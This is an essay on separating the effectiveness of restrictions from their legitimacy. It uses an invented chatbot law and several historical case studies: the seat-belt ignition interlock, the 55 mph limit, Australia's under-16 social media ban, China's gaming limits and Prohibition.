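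Take an invented chatbot law. In some state, 100 teenagers a year come to a certain kind of serious harm, and in 50 of these cases a companion chatbot is a necessary part of the story. The law covers the chatbots involved in 80% of those 50 cases, which is 40. Providers comply in 60% of the 40, which leaves 24 cases that the law could prevent. But half of those 24 teenagers find an uncovered chatbot that harms them just as badly. The law has prevented 12 cases:

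0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

So a law with 60% compliance removes 12% of the harm. If lawmakers hoped to halve the harm, the law's effectiveness score is 12 / 50, or 0.24.

The breakdown also shows where more effort would help. Perfect compliance would raise the reduction from 12% to 20%. Keeping compliance at 60% but cutting the share replaced by substitutes from 50% to 10% would raise it to almost 22%. A regulator who only tracks compliance would probably spend the money on inspections and never consider reducing substitution. Even if everything went perfectly, the law would remove only half of the harm.

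Substitution is the hardest part to estimate because the substitutes are often outside the regulator's view, and not all of them are harmful. In Australia, children used messaging platforms and online games more often after the law began, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety did not list as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Holt (2026) reported in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. Lawmakers may have wanted children to message friends instead of scrolling through videos, so the calculation should include only substitutes that bring back the same harm.

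The formula leaves out side effects. In the Australian survey, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. This may put children at risk in ways lawmakers never intended. The formula also leaves out lost benefits, such as the comfort a lonely teenager got from a chatbot.

The formula also treats the four parts as independent, but they seldom are. If the invented law covered every chatbot instead of 80% of them, more teenagers might turn to programs that run on their own computers. If that raised the share replaced by substitutes from 50% to 60%, the law would still prevent only 12 cases, despite the extra coverage. Averages can also mislead, because the providers that comply may be the careful ones that did little harm in the first place. If 60% of providers comply but they account for only 20% of the covered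 cases, the reduction falls from 12% to 4%.

The way children influence one another can help a rule work. The share of Australian children who thought that most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. If using social media seems less normal, fewer children may start later, including on platforms the law does not cover, and this effect could grow over time.

### Rules that only buy time

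Some restrictions cannot prevent anything permanently, and their makers know it. For example, a company might build a model that is very good at finding software flaws and at first offer it only to software makers, so that they can fix their products before attackers have the same tool. The company expects a rival to publish an equally capable model eventually.

Suppose the release would have been in January 2028 and the rival publishes in July. An evaluator who checks in April finds no attackers with such a model and calls the release limit a complete success. Another who checks in August finds anyone can have one and calls the limit a complete failure. Both have measured the wrong thing. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argues that the Helm and Sprinz score does not handle time adequately, and this example shows one way the score can go wrong.

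Such a rule is measured by the number of months it gains. Here the limit gained six. If the company had hoped for 24, the score is 6 / 24, or 0.25. The evaluator still needs a counterfactual, because attackers' access can depend on more than one company's decision. If another developer would have held its own model back until July anyway, the evaluator has to ask what each decision added.

The delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Six months may have been enough if software makers repair most of the serious flaws by July, even though the company wanted longer. If they repair none, the delay will have been real but useless. An evaluation should therefore report both the length of the delay and what people did with it.

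### Catastrophes that have not happened

Other restrictions aim to prevent something that may never happen, such as an attacker using AI to make a biological weapon. Ten years without an attack under such a rule would not show that it worked, because there would probably have been no attack without the rule either.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without the rule, and the rule halves this if it works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% if the rule does nothing and about 95% if it works. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after ten such years, raise the probability that the rule works from 50% to only about 51%. It would take nearly 600 years without a catastrophe for that evidence alone to favour the rule by 20 to 1.

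A single catastrophe wouldn't settle whether the rule works either. Even a working rule would leave about a 5% chance of one within the ten years, compared with nearly 10% if the rule did nothing. A catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the rule, but only by about two to one, and people would probably treat it as stronger evidence than that.

An evaluator can look at earlier steps in the chain instead. For acid rain, Helm and Sprinz measured emissions rather than damage to lakes and forests, because data on environmental damage are often poor and the damage can take years to respond. For a rule against AI-assisted weapons, an evaluator could count how many unapproved people got access to a dangerous model, or how often testers got past its safeguards. Evaluators can study coverage, compliance and substitution in this way without waiting for an attack. The last part of the breakdown,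 the share of the harm that depends on the restricted activity, is harder to estimate. Scientists know a good deal about how sulphur harms a lake, but much less about how far access to a model raises the chance of a successful attack. Such evidence is therefore better at showing that a rule is failing, for example because unapproved people easily get the model, than at showing that the rule has made a catastrophe less likely.

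### Effective at what price

Effectiveness is also different from efficiency, which takes a rule's cost into account. Suppose the invented chatbot law costs providers and users $60 million a year, or $5 million for each of the 12 cases it prevents. If a school counselling programme could prevent 12 cases for $6 million, the law would be just as effective but far less efficient. Few people would want to switch off every chatbot in the state, even though doing so would be very effective against harm from chatbots.

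Helm and Sprinz give the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would agree is good in principle but which seems far too expensive. This is one reason their target takes into account the cost of cutting pollution, instead of being the cleanest air possible. Even so, the score doesn't reflect waste by countries that overshoot. Finland cut its sulphur emissions by 79% when the best joint outcome required only 64%, and it received the same top score as it would have for stopping at 64%. According to Helm and Sprinz, one reason countries overshoot is that a government can hardly demand large cuts from its neighbours while doing little itself.

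Young found it "disturbing" that a treaty could earn a high score while doing more harm than good overall. Hovi and colleagues defended a narrow score, arguing that other researchers can check it more easily than an index that combines many kinds of harm and benefit, though they agreed that later versions should consider including more. A narrow score is useful as long as nobody mistakes it for a judgment of the whole rule. If a restriction reaches its target but costs so much that legislators repeal it, it has not failed in either effectiveness or legitimacy.

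## Four restrictions that failed mainly in one way

The distinction between legitimacy and effectiveness is only useful if a restriction can go badly wrong in one way while doing tolerably well in the other. If the two always rose and fell together, there would be little point in measuring them separately.

Two American traffic rules of the 1970s changed how people drove, but Congress abolished both after drivers resisted them. Most parents support Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, yet most children under 16 still use social media. China's limits on children's gaming probably belong in the same category as the Australian ban, although it is much harder to find out what Chinese families think of them. None of the four is a pure case, and each could reasonably be classified differently.

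### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s American cars had seat belts, but few people wore them. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was hoping for air bags, which work without any action by the occupant. Meanwhile, it tried to make belts harder to ignore. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), most new cars from January 1972 had a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers got around this by knotting the belt or buckling it once and tucking it behind the seat.

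When air bags were delayed, NHTSA required an ignition interlock on all new cars from August 15, 1973. The engine would start only if the people in the front seats sat down first and then pulled out or fastened their belts, so keeping a belt permanently buckled no longer worked as a bypass.

The interlock raised belt use, at least at first. The researcher Leon Robertson recorded belt use at 138 sites in six urban areas, and reported in 1975 that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, wore a belt. In 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer, 28% did. The share wearing both a lap and a shoulder belt was 48% in the 1974 cars and 7% in the 1973 cars. The buzzer seems to have had almost no effect, since 25% of drivers wore a belt in 1972 cars with one and 23% did in 1972 cars without one. A government study in 19 cities found a larger effect from the interlock, with 67% of drivers belted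 in 1974 cars and 28% in 1973 cars.

The effectiveness score from the previous section gives a rough measure of the interlock's effect. If the 1973 cars show what would have happened without the interlock, and the target is that nobody drives unbelted, the rule scores (72 − 41) / 72, or 0.43, on Robertson's figures and 0.54 on the government's. These scores measure belt use rather than lives saved, but belt use is a good proxy here because there is little doubt that belts save lives when people wear them.

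In 1974, after the rule had been in force for little more than a year, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. NHTSA had some warning. Before the rule took effect, it had paid for a study of drivers in rental cars, and about a third of them said they would disconnect the device if it were in their own car. Drivers liked the more demanding systems less. The agency went ahead without larger trials.

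The replacement was a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When researchers tested it on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore both belts, compared with 12.8% in cars with no reminder. The requirement was still in force thirty years later. Congress had replaced an effective device that drivers hated with one that didn't bother them but had almost no effect. The two rules had the same purpose and came from the same agency within two years of each other, so they are unusually good evidence that a rule's effectiveness and its public acceptance can vary separately.

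The interlock was still having an effect when Congress repealed it, but that effect was shrinking, which is one reason to doubt that it belongs among the effective rules. According to the Transportation Research Board, many motorists eventually disconnected or bypassed it, and belt use in the 1974 cars fell as they did. If Congress had kept the rule for ten years, it might have become both hated and useless. Even so, the interlock roughly doubled belt use in the 1974 cars. The 59% and 67% are averages for all the 1974 cars that the observers saw, including any whose owners had already disabled it.

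It is less clear that drivers thought the rule was wrong and not just irritating. They could not even idle the engine or creep along a driveway without a belt. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred mandatory automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that "force" behaviour, whether by interlock or by fines. That suggests an objection to compulsion, but many people who seldom wore belts also told the interviewers that belts were uncomfortable or even dangerous. Someone could dislike belts for those reasons without thinking the government had no right to require them.

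The objection to compulsion did not last. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear belts in 1984, and 30 more states followed by 1987. National belt use rose from 14% to 42% in those three years, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. It reached 91.3% among adults in front seats in 2025, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Americans had refused to let a machine make them buckle up in 1974, but they came to accept police enforcement. They seem to have rejected that rule at that time, not the aim of getting people to wear belts.

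### Fifty-five miles an hour

In January 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, President Richard Nixon signed a law meant to save fuel by withholding federal highway money from any state with a speed limit above 55 miles per hour. Deaths on American roads fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 in 1974, and by the time Congress made the limit permanent a year later, safety had become a large part of the case for it.

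The limit saved only some of those 9,000 lives, since people also drove less when petrol was scarce. *55: A Decade of Experience* (National Research Council, 1984) attributed 3,000 to 5,000 of them to slower and more even speeds. It estimated that the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year in 1983, when petrol was plentiful again.

The limit saved these lives although drivers broke it constantly. Federal law required each state to show that at least half its drivers on 55 mph roads were obeying the limit, and some states struggled to do so. When New York monitored its interstate highways in the spring of 1982, 83% of drivers were speeding. Montana fined daytime speeders five dollars for wasting a resource and did not put the offence on their driving record.

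A speed limit that most drivers break can still save thousands of lives, because compliance is a yes-or-no measure while the danger of a crash rises with speed. A driver who does 62 mph under a limit of 55 might do 73 under a limit of 70. She breaks both limits, but she is safer under the first. A regulator who judged the 55 limit by its compliance rate would have considered it a serious failure. The breakdown in the previous section would also miss the safety gain, because it treats compliance as the share of an activity that stops.

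Congress let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstates in 1987 and abolished the national limit in 1995. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-Term Effects of Repealing the National Maximum Speed Limit in the United States*, compared deaths across states and types of road from 1995 to 2005. They estimated that higher limits had raised road deaths by 3.2% overall and by 9.1% on rural interstates. In total, they attributed about 12,500 deaths over the period to the higher limits (95% confidence interval: roughly 8,700 to 16,400).

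On balance, the evidence is that the slower limit saved lives, though probably fewer than its supporters believed in 1974. Lave and Elias (1994) disagree. In *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, they found that after the 1987 change, death rates fell by 3.4% to 5.1% in states that adopted a 65 mph limit, compared with states that did not. They suggested that the higher limit let police move from the interstates, which were already the safest roads, to more dangerous ones, and that some drivers switched from back roads to the interstates. This is a good reason to count deaths on all roads, not only where the limit changed. Friedman and colleagues did this for the later, larger change and still found more deaths.

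The rule did much worse on its original aim of saving fuel. Even the more generous estimates put the saving at about 2% of what American road vehicles burned. Someone who judges the rule by that aim could reasonably call it ineffective. Counting it among the rules that worked means accepting that its purpose changed in 1975, when Congress kept it partly for safety.

The public's rejection of the 55 limit is also less clear-cut than its rejection of the interlock. Opinion polls regularly found majorities in favour of 55, so many Americans must have supported the limit while breaking it. That looks more like weakness of will than a belief that the rule was wrong. Western states, with their long empty roads, had a more principled objection: Washington had no right to set their speed limits by threatening their highway money. This was plainly a complaint about legitimacy, and it was prominent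 in the campaign for repeal.

People also objected to the time the 55 mph limit took. The National Research Council estimated that it added about a billion hours a year to Americans' time on the road. At 3,000 lives saved a year, that is about 330,000 hours, or 38 years, for each life. A legislator might vote for repeal because of that figure alone while fully accepting that Congress had the right to set the limit. To the extent that such votes decided the matter, the repeal was not a legitimacy failure. The 55 mph limit is therefore a weaker case of legitimacy failure than the interlock, though it was still repealed while it was doing some good.

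### Support for Australia's under-16 rule

Australia's ban, which took effect in December 2025, has the opposite problem. A YouGov poll in November 2024, shortly before Parliament passed the ban, found that 77% of Australians supported it. The regulator, eSafety, surveyed parents of children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban began and again about three months later. Support was 68.6% before and 68.1% after, while opposition fell from 23.1% to 21.1%.

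These figures stayed stable even though little had changed in most of the families. Nearly half the parents (48.0%) worried that the rule would not work well for every child, and many could see that their own child was still on TikTok, but they went on supporting it. Some had practical reasons, since a rule can help a parent refuse a child even if the platform never enforces it. One parent told eSafety that the law "has made saying no so much easier".

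The legislation requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children from having accounts, and those that don't risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. It places no duty on children or parents, who face no penalty if a child keeps an account. Parents mostly approve of the law, but teenagers lose something they value.

### How the regulator is studying it

eSafety's evaluation is one of the most careful studies of a technology restriction so far, and its design is worth setting out because it determines which conclusions the numbers can support. In November and December 2025, before the law took effect, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It plans to follow these families for two years, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. The surveys are only part of it. Some families have agreed to let software record how they use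 their phones, researchers will hold interviews and focus groups, and the team will also draw on administrative records.

| Survey | Dates |
|---|---|
| Baseline | November–December 2025 |
| Three months | March–April 2026 |
| Six months | June–July 2026 |
| Twelve months | November–December 2026 |
| Twenty-four months | November–December 2027 |

For the three-month survey, eSafety questioned only a quarter of the families, to avoid overburdening the rest. It received answers from 1,021 parent-child pairs and excluded children who had already turned 16. The published results, including the fall in account ownership from 52.4% to 42.1%, come from the remaining 803 children aged 10 to 15, rather than the full 4,121. The team counted a change as real only if chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time, a stricter standard than usual but sensible with so many questions.

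The Social Research Centre, the company that ran the survey, drew families from two panels. According to its technical report, *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), 475 pairs came from a panel whose members the company had picked at random, and 546 from a commercial panel without random selection. The company weights the second group to resemble the first. It expects to keep 78% of the random panel's families until the end of 2027, but only 8% of the commercial panel's. Families that answer five surveys in two years are probably more organised than average and may be stricter about screens, so the later results could be too favourable.

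There is also no control group, because the law applied to every Australian under 16 on the same day. eSafety can compare children only with their own past. It tries to make up for this by setting out in advance how the law should work: platforms remove accounts, children spend less time on the platforms, they meet fewer harms, and their health and development improve. If an early step does not happen, later changes probably have some other cause. Children did more homework after the law began, for example, but eSafety notes that the school calendar may explain this.

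### Where the accounts went

eSafety surveyed the same 803 children twice, so it could see what lay behind the ten-point fall. It found that 37% had an account on a restricted platform in both surveys, about 13% had one only in the first, and 5% had one only in the second. Most of the 13% kept using the platforms without an account of their own (10% of all the children), and the rest stopped using them (3%).

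The biggest fall in accounts was on YouTube, from 33.2% to 23.3%, but anyone can watch YouTube without logging in. The share of children who used it fell only from 78.0% to 73.6%, too small a change to meet eSafety's standard. A child who watches the same videos while logged out might be slightly safer, for instance if the recommendations are less personal, but supporters of the law had hoped for much more.

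With the baseline as the counterfactual and zero accounts as the target, the rule's effectiveness score is

(52.4 − 42.1) / (52.4 − 0) = 0.20

This number is rough for several reasons. If account ownership would have risen to 55% without the law as the children got older, the score is 0.23. The target of zero accounts is also stricter than the law's own standard of reasonable steps. Finally, having an account is not itself a harm, and the score is lower for measures closer to what Parliament wanted for children. For use of a restricted platform, with or without an account, it is (85.9 − 81.5) / 85.9, or about 0.05. For sleep, self-esteem and distress, where eSafety found no change, it is roughly zero.

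### The comparison at sixteen

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to make up for the lack of a control group. They surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law and reached 408 of them again about three months after it. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months is much like one aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law reduces social media use, use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and when its assumptions hold it can be nearly as convincing as a randomised trial.

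Barnes and colleagues found no clear jump. News reports took this as proof that the ban had failed, and Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study assessing early evidence of association* that all the Australian studies pointed to the conclusion that "a simple ban is ineffective". The study is too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. The estimate for daily use relied on only 87 teenagers who were close enough to 16, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 92 percentage points in one direction to 83 in the other. That range includes almost every possible effect, from ending daily use to making it nearly universal. Barnes and colleagues had planned the sample to detect a difference of 45 points, and they write that a modest but meaningful reduction remains possible.

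Their simpler figures are more informative. Among those aged 14 and 15, the share using social media every day fell from 78% to 69%, while among those aged 16 and over it rose from 80% to 89%. If the older group shows how the younger one would have changed without the law, daily use would have reached 87% instead of 69%, which gives the law a score of about 0.21. That is close to the score for accounts, but the agreement may be luck. The older group had only about 100 teenagers, some of them had only just turned 16, and people that age may be increasing their use for reasons that don't apply to younger ones. Still, a fifth is a better guess at the early effect on teenagers' daily use than zero or a half.

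The study's findings on teenagers' continued use match eSafety's. More than 85% of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the past week, most of them through their own account. Two-thirds of these users had encountered an age check, but the most common kind only required them to state their age.

### Later surveys

The first results came early, but later ones have not looked very different so far. These come from several smaller or less careful surveys covering the months since April. eSafety scheduled its six-month survey for June and July 2026, and Barnes and colleagues planned to question their teenagers again in December.

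In May, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,500 Australians aged 13 to 15 for a television programme (Greenhalgh, *Majority of teens still using social media despite Federal Government ban*). In June, AdNews described a report by the data company Pureprofile, which found that only 31% of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, and that nearly half of those had passed for 16 or older (*Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026). The most recent figures, from July, come from researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities, who compared 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 with a similar group from February 2024 and found about the same daily social media use in both (Xinhua, *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban*, 2026).

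| Survey | Period | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | March–April 2026 | 10–15 | 81.5% used a restricted platform in the past four weeks |
| YouGov, in Greenhalgh | May 2026 | 13–15 | 85% used social media daily |
| Pureprofile, in AdNews | June 2026 | Under 16 | 78% still used social media platforms |
| James Cook and Deakin, in Xinhua | July 2026 | 14–15 | 105 of 136 (77%) had kept or opened an account |

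The rows measure different things in different age groups, so the small differences between them are not meaningful. But none of the surveys found that most children had left the platforms. Use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat among children aged 10 to 15 was rising again by August, according to data from the parental-control app Qustodio reported in CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026). Families who install such an app watch their children more closely than most, so the rise is probably not limited to them.

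### Has the rule failed, or has nobody tried it?

Defenders of the law say that platforms have barely begun to apply it. In a commentary on the study, Amrit Kaur Purba wrote that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*, 2026). The government has compared the rule to the minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Presumably the point is that few people want to abolish the drinking age because teenagers still drink.

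Both points are fair. Barnes and colleagues mention that visits to pornography sites fell by 30% to 50% after Britain introduced age checks, so checks can have a large effect when websites carry them out. eSafety moved towards enforcement at the end of March 2026, and heavier pressure may yet raise the score. But a rule that is ineffective because it was poorly implemented is still ineffective, though this explanation is fairly hopeful because it suggests a remedy. The Australian rule was failing through July, but it is too early to call the failure permanent.

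One could also argue that the rule failed because teenagers rejected it, which would put it with the interlock. Teenagers were its main opponents. Before the law took effect, 43.8% of the children in eSafety's survey expected it to affect them badly, and 19.3% expected it to do them good. On average, they thought children should be allowed accounts at 13.6, while their parents said about 15. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, attributed the mixed support for the rule to how many adolescents see social media as critical to their social lives. Two 15-year-olds challenged the law in the High Court with a campaign group's help, and Reddit brought its own case. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that hearings were due in November 2026.

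If rejection had caused the failure, though, the children who kept their accounts should mostly have been evading the checks. They mostly had no need to. eSafety asked them why they still had an account, and they could give more than one reason:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
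| They used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them around the check | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN, which hides a user's location | 7.4% |

Many of these children may have lied about their age years ago, when the platforms' own minimum age was 13. The reasons that involve deliberately beating the new checks all rank near the bottom. It is unknown whether teenagers would defy the rule in large numbers if platforms checked ages properly.

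After three months, 65.4% of the children said the law had made no difference to them, and 19.9% reported a bad effect, less than half the share that had expected one. Weak enforcement seems to have limited anger at the rule a good deal. The current acceptance is therefore less impressive than it looks, because most of the people who stand to lose the most have yet to be affected. eSafety did not ask the children in either survey whether they supported the rule, but plans to do so in later ones. For now, acceptance of the rule is well documented only among adults.

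### Children's gaming hours in China

China has limited children's gaming for longer and far more strictly. Rules from November 2019 allowed under-18s 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays, with none at night. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Games companies have to check players' identities against official records and log children out.

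Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, tested whether the 2019 rules had worked. They compared heavy play before and after the rules began, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play in China from Unity, whose software runs many games. Unlike the Australian surveys, these records do not depend on what people remember or will admit. An account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rules as before. The team had decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling as too small to matter, and concluded there was no sign of a reduction. A further analysis of the 2021 rules produced a similar result.

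The records did not include players' ages, so Zendle and colleagues measured heavy play by everyone, while the rules applied only to children. If children made up 20% of heavy players and the rules halved their heavy play, total heavy play would fall by 10%. A 30% rise among adults would then be enough to produce the 14% increase that the team found, and adults may well have played more for reasons unrelated to the rules. The threshold is also a problem. Even if every child in this example had given up heavy gaming, the total would have fallen by only a fifth, well short of the halving that would match a doubling in the other direction. The study is good evidence against a collapse in heavy gaming across China, but much weaker evidence about children.

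Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that under-18s accounted for 0.7% of the time people spent on its games in China in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. This suggests that the rules worked very well, but Tencent can count only the players who are registered as children. It counts a twelve-year-old who plays on his grandmother's account as an adult. Companies and officials also had strong reasons to announce a success. Tencent's figures fell sharply and Unity's did not, but both could be accurate if many children moved to adults' accounts, or to smaller games with laxer checks. Nobody has shown how many did.

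So the effect on children remains uncertain, and "missing its aim" is a tentative verdict. It rests mostly on the lack of any visible fall in heavy play overall. Acceptance is even harder to establish. Many Chinese parents had complained about gaming for years and may well have welcomed the rules. But their public praise and the absence of protest are both weak evidence in a country where criticising government policy can be risky. Surveys are weak evidence too, unless respondents are sure that nobody will trace their answers.

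Behaviour isn't much of a guide either. A father who lends his son an identity number may think the state has no right to decide when a child plays, may approve of the rule for other people's children, or may just want a quiet evening. In Australia, a researcher can ask him why he did it and have some confidence in the answer. In China, the same loan would show up, if at all, as another adult playing late at night.

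## How each failure can cause the other

The seat-belt interlock and Australia's ban on children's accounts suggest that how widely a rule is accepted doesn't always match how well it works. But poor results may turn people against a rule, and public opposition may make a rule work badly. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf goes further and counts good results as a source of legitimacy. If that makes results part of legitimacy, separate measures of legitimacy and effectiveness will partly measure the same thing.

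### Scharpf's objection

People who think a government legitimate feel obliged to obey it. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) argues that in modern Western democracies this sense of obligation depends on trust in institutions. Citizens may trust institutions that respond to what they want, which Scharpf calls input legitimacy, or "government by the people". They may also trust institutions that generally find effective solutions to common problems, which he calls output legitimacy, or "government for the people". Nobody elects the governors of an independent central bank, for instance, so public acceptance of the bank's power probably depends a good deal on whether it keeps prices stable.

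Applied to a single restriction, the objection has three steps:

1. People accept a rule partly because it solves a problem.
2. Solving the problem is therefore part of the rule's legitimacy.
3. A rule that solves nothing lacks part of its legitimacy, so nobody can assess legitimacy and effectiveness separately.

The first step is often true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Exercise makes people fit, but some people exercise a great deal and stay unfit. Similarly, the interlock got results without winning drivers over, and Australian parents kept supporting a ban that had achieved little. Lipset's stable democracies kept their legitimacy through the slump of the 1930s, which they could not have done if legitimacy consisted of good results.

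Scharpf's definition also separates legitimacy from effectiveness. He defines output legitimacy as trust that institutions will solve problems, and people can trust an institution that is failing or distrust one that is succeeding. He adds that a democracy's strength in one respect cannot fully make up for weakness in another, which would make little sense if they were the same.

The objection still holds as a claim about causes. Results can raise or lower acceptance, usually after a delay, and only to the extent that people notice them. Acceptance also affects results. Scharpf (2007) points out in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* that a government that cannot count on voluntary compliance has to rely on extensive and expensive monitoring and punishment. The more a rule interferes with things people care about, as a ban on alcohol does for many people, the more it depends on their believing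 it is rightful.

### How much did Prohibition reduce drinking?

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the making, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks, which the law defined as anything above 0.5% alcohol. Prohibition had wide support at first. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives voted for it by 278 to 126, and almost 80% of American counties already had some form of local or state ban. In February 1933, House Democrats and Republicans voted for repeal by 288 to 121.

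There are no figures for how much Americans drank during Prohibition, so researchers use substitutes such as arrests for drunkenness and deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking usually causes. Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, combined death, mental health and crime statistics. Camilo García-Jimeno (2011), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, estimated the supply of alcohol from arrests, police spending and homicides in 66 cities, and García-Jimeno (2016) revised the figures when he published the paper. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, studied cirrhosis deaths state by state. Their results conflict:

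| Study | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miron and Zwiebel | Drinking | Fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then returned to 60–70% |
| García-Jimeno, 2011 draft | Supply of alcohol | Fell by about 35% at most, then recovered |
| García-Jimeno, 2016 version | Size of the alcohol market | Returned to 60% of its earlier level |
| Dills and Miron | Cirrhosis deaths | 10–20% lower because of the national ban |

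García-Jimeno's published version implies a deeper fall in the market than the draft does, because a market that recovered to 60% must have shrunk by more than 40%. This puts the published version closer to Miron and Zwiebel.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would have happened without the national ban. Drunkenness arrests fell from about 18 to 7 per 1,000 people, but most of the fall came before 1920, as states adopted their own bans. Arrests started to rise again in 1920, when the national ban began. The death rate from cirrhosis averaged 7.3 per 100,000 during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997, and several writers had credited the ban with halving it. But Dills and Miron point out that the rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low by 1919. They found that state bans explained little of this early fall. Federal measures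 against alcohol before 1920 may have contributed, but other causes probably contributed more.

The cirrhosis death rate is also an imperfect measure of drinking. Cirrhosis usually results from years of heavy drinking, so the rate may barely reflect drinking by people who had a few beers on Saturdays. A ban could have reduced ordinary drinking by a third and cirrhosis by much less.

Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, is more sceptical still. He concludes that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests that the ban made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden, and that bootleggers, who paid no taxes and ignored regulations, could sell almost as cheaply as legal brewers had.

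A test in García-Jimeno's supplement to the 2016 paper suggests that restricting supply did matter. It compares cities that were already dry by how much of their state's border adjoined other dry states. A ban in a neighboring state makes alcohol harder to get, but there is no obvious reason it would make people want alcohol more. Dry cities had about 10% fewer drunkenness arrests where the dry share of the border was 29 percentage points higher. This pattern appears among 236 cities but not among the 66 with the most complete records, so the evidence is only moderately strong.

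The ban probably reduced drinking a good deal at first and less later. If the target was no drinking, and drinking would otherwise have stayed at its old level, Miron and Zwiebel's figures give an effectiveness score of about 0.7 early on and 0.3 to 0.4 by the end. The true scores may be lower, since drinking seems to have been falling before 1920.

### Places that never accepted the ban

Congress gave the federal enforcement agency little money because it expected local police to do most of the work. Enforcement therefore depended on what local voters thought of the ban. García-Jimeno reports that in the large cities of the Northeast and the Great Lakes, where many residents saw Prohibition as something rural America had imposed on them, police enforced it weakly and people mostly ignored it. Judges and juries were lenient, and some courts held "bargain days", when offenders could plead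 guilty and pay a small fine. Courts also had a practical reason to hold these days, because by 1925 Prohibition cases made up 80% of federal criminal prosecutions.

New York State repealed its own Prohibition enforcement law in 1923 and left enforcement to federal agents. Homicide had not yet peaked, and García-Jimeno attributes the repeal more to the moral views of the state's large urban population than to crime. In New York, then, public rejection of the ban seems to have come first and made it less effective.

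Weak enforcement doesn't always mean that people reject a law, though. In Oklahoma, a judge said that nobody could win an election for sheriff if voters knew he intended to enforce the state's ban on alcohol. Yet Oklahoma was one of six states that stayed dry after the repeal of national Prohibition, so its voters seem to have supported the ban more than its enforcement.

The European Union depends on its member states in much the same way. According to Scharpf, Germany committed to destroying 400,000 cows during the mad cow disease crisis but killed only 80,000 after violent protests by animal protection groups. The beef market had also recovered somewhat, so the protests may not fully explain the shortfall.

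### A model of voters who learn

Opposition from the start explains New York better than it explains the places that wanted Prohibition in 1919 and voted against it by 1933. To explain those, García-Jimeno built a mathematical model in which people learn from a ban's results. It works like this:

1. Each citizen has a moral view about other people's drinking, which never changes and which parents pass on to their children. Each also has a belief about how enforcing the ban affects crime, which can change. The two tend to go together, so people who strongly disapprove of alcohol also expect the ban to go well.
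2. Citizens vote on how much of the city's budget to spend on police, and the majority gets its way.
3. Police spending makes alcohol harder to find. It can also raise the homicide rate, for example by driving out small, peaceful sellers and leaving the trade to gangs.
4. Citizens see the homicide rate and revise their beliefs about what enforcement does.
5. With their new beliefs, they vote for a different police budget, and the cycle starts again.

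In the model, the national ban is fixed, because no single city could end it. But a voter who comes to think that enforcement causes murders also has a reason to vote for repeal.

The extra crime in the third step is

extra crime = θ × M × (1 − e^(−E))

where M is the size the illegal market would have with no enforcement, E is the strength of enforcement, and θ (theta) is the number that citizens are trying to learn. If the police ignore the ban, E is 0 and so is the extra crime. As enforcement gets stricter, extra crime approaches θ × M. A city where many people want to drink has a large M, so the same policing produces more violence there. If θ is negative, enforcement reduces crime, as the ban's supporters had promised.

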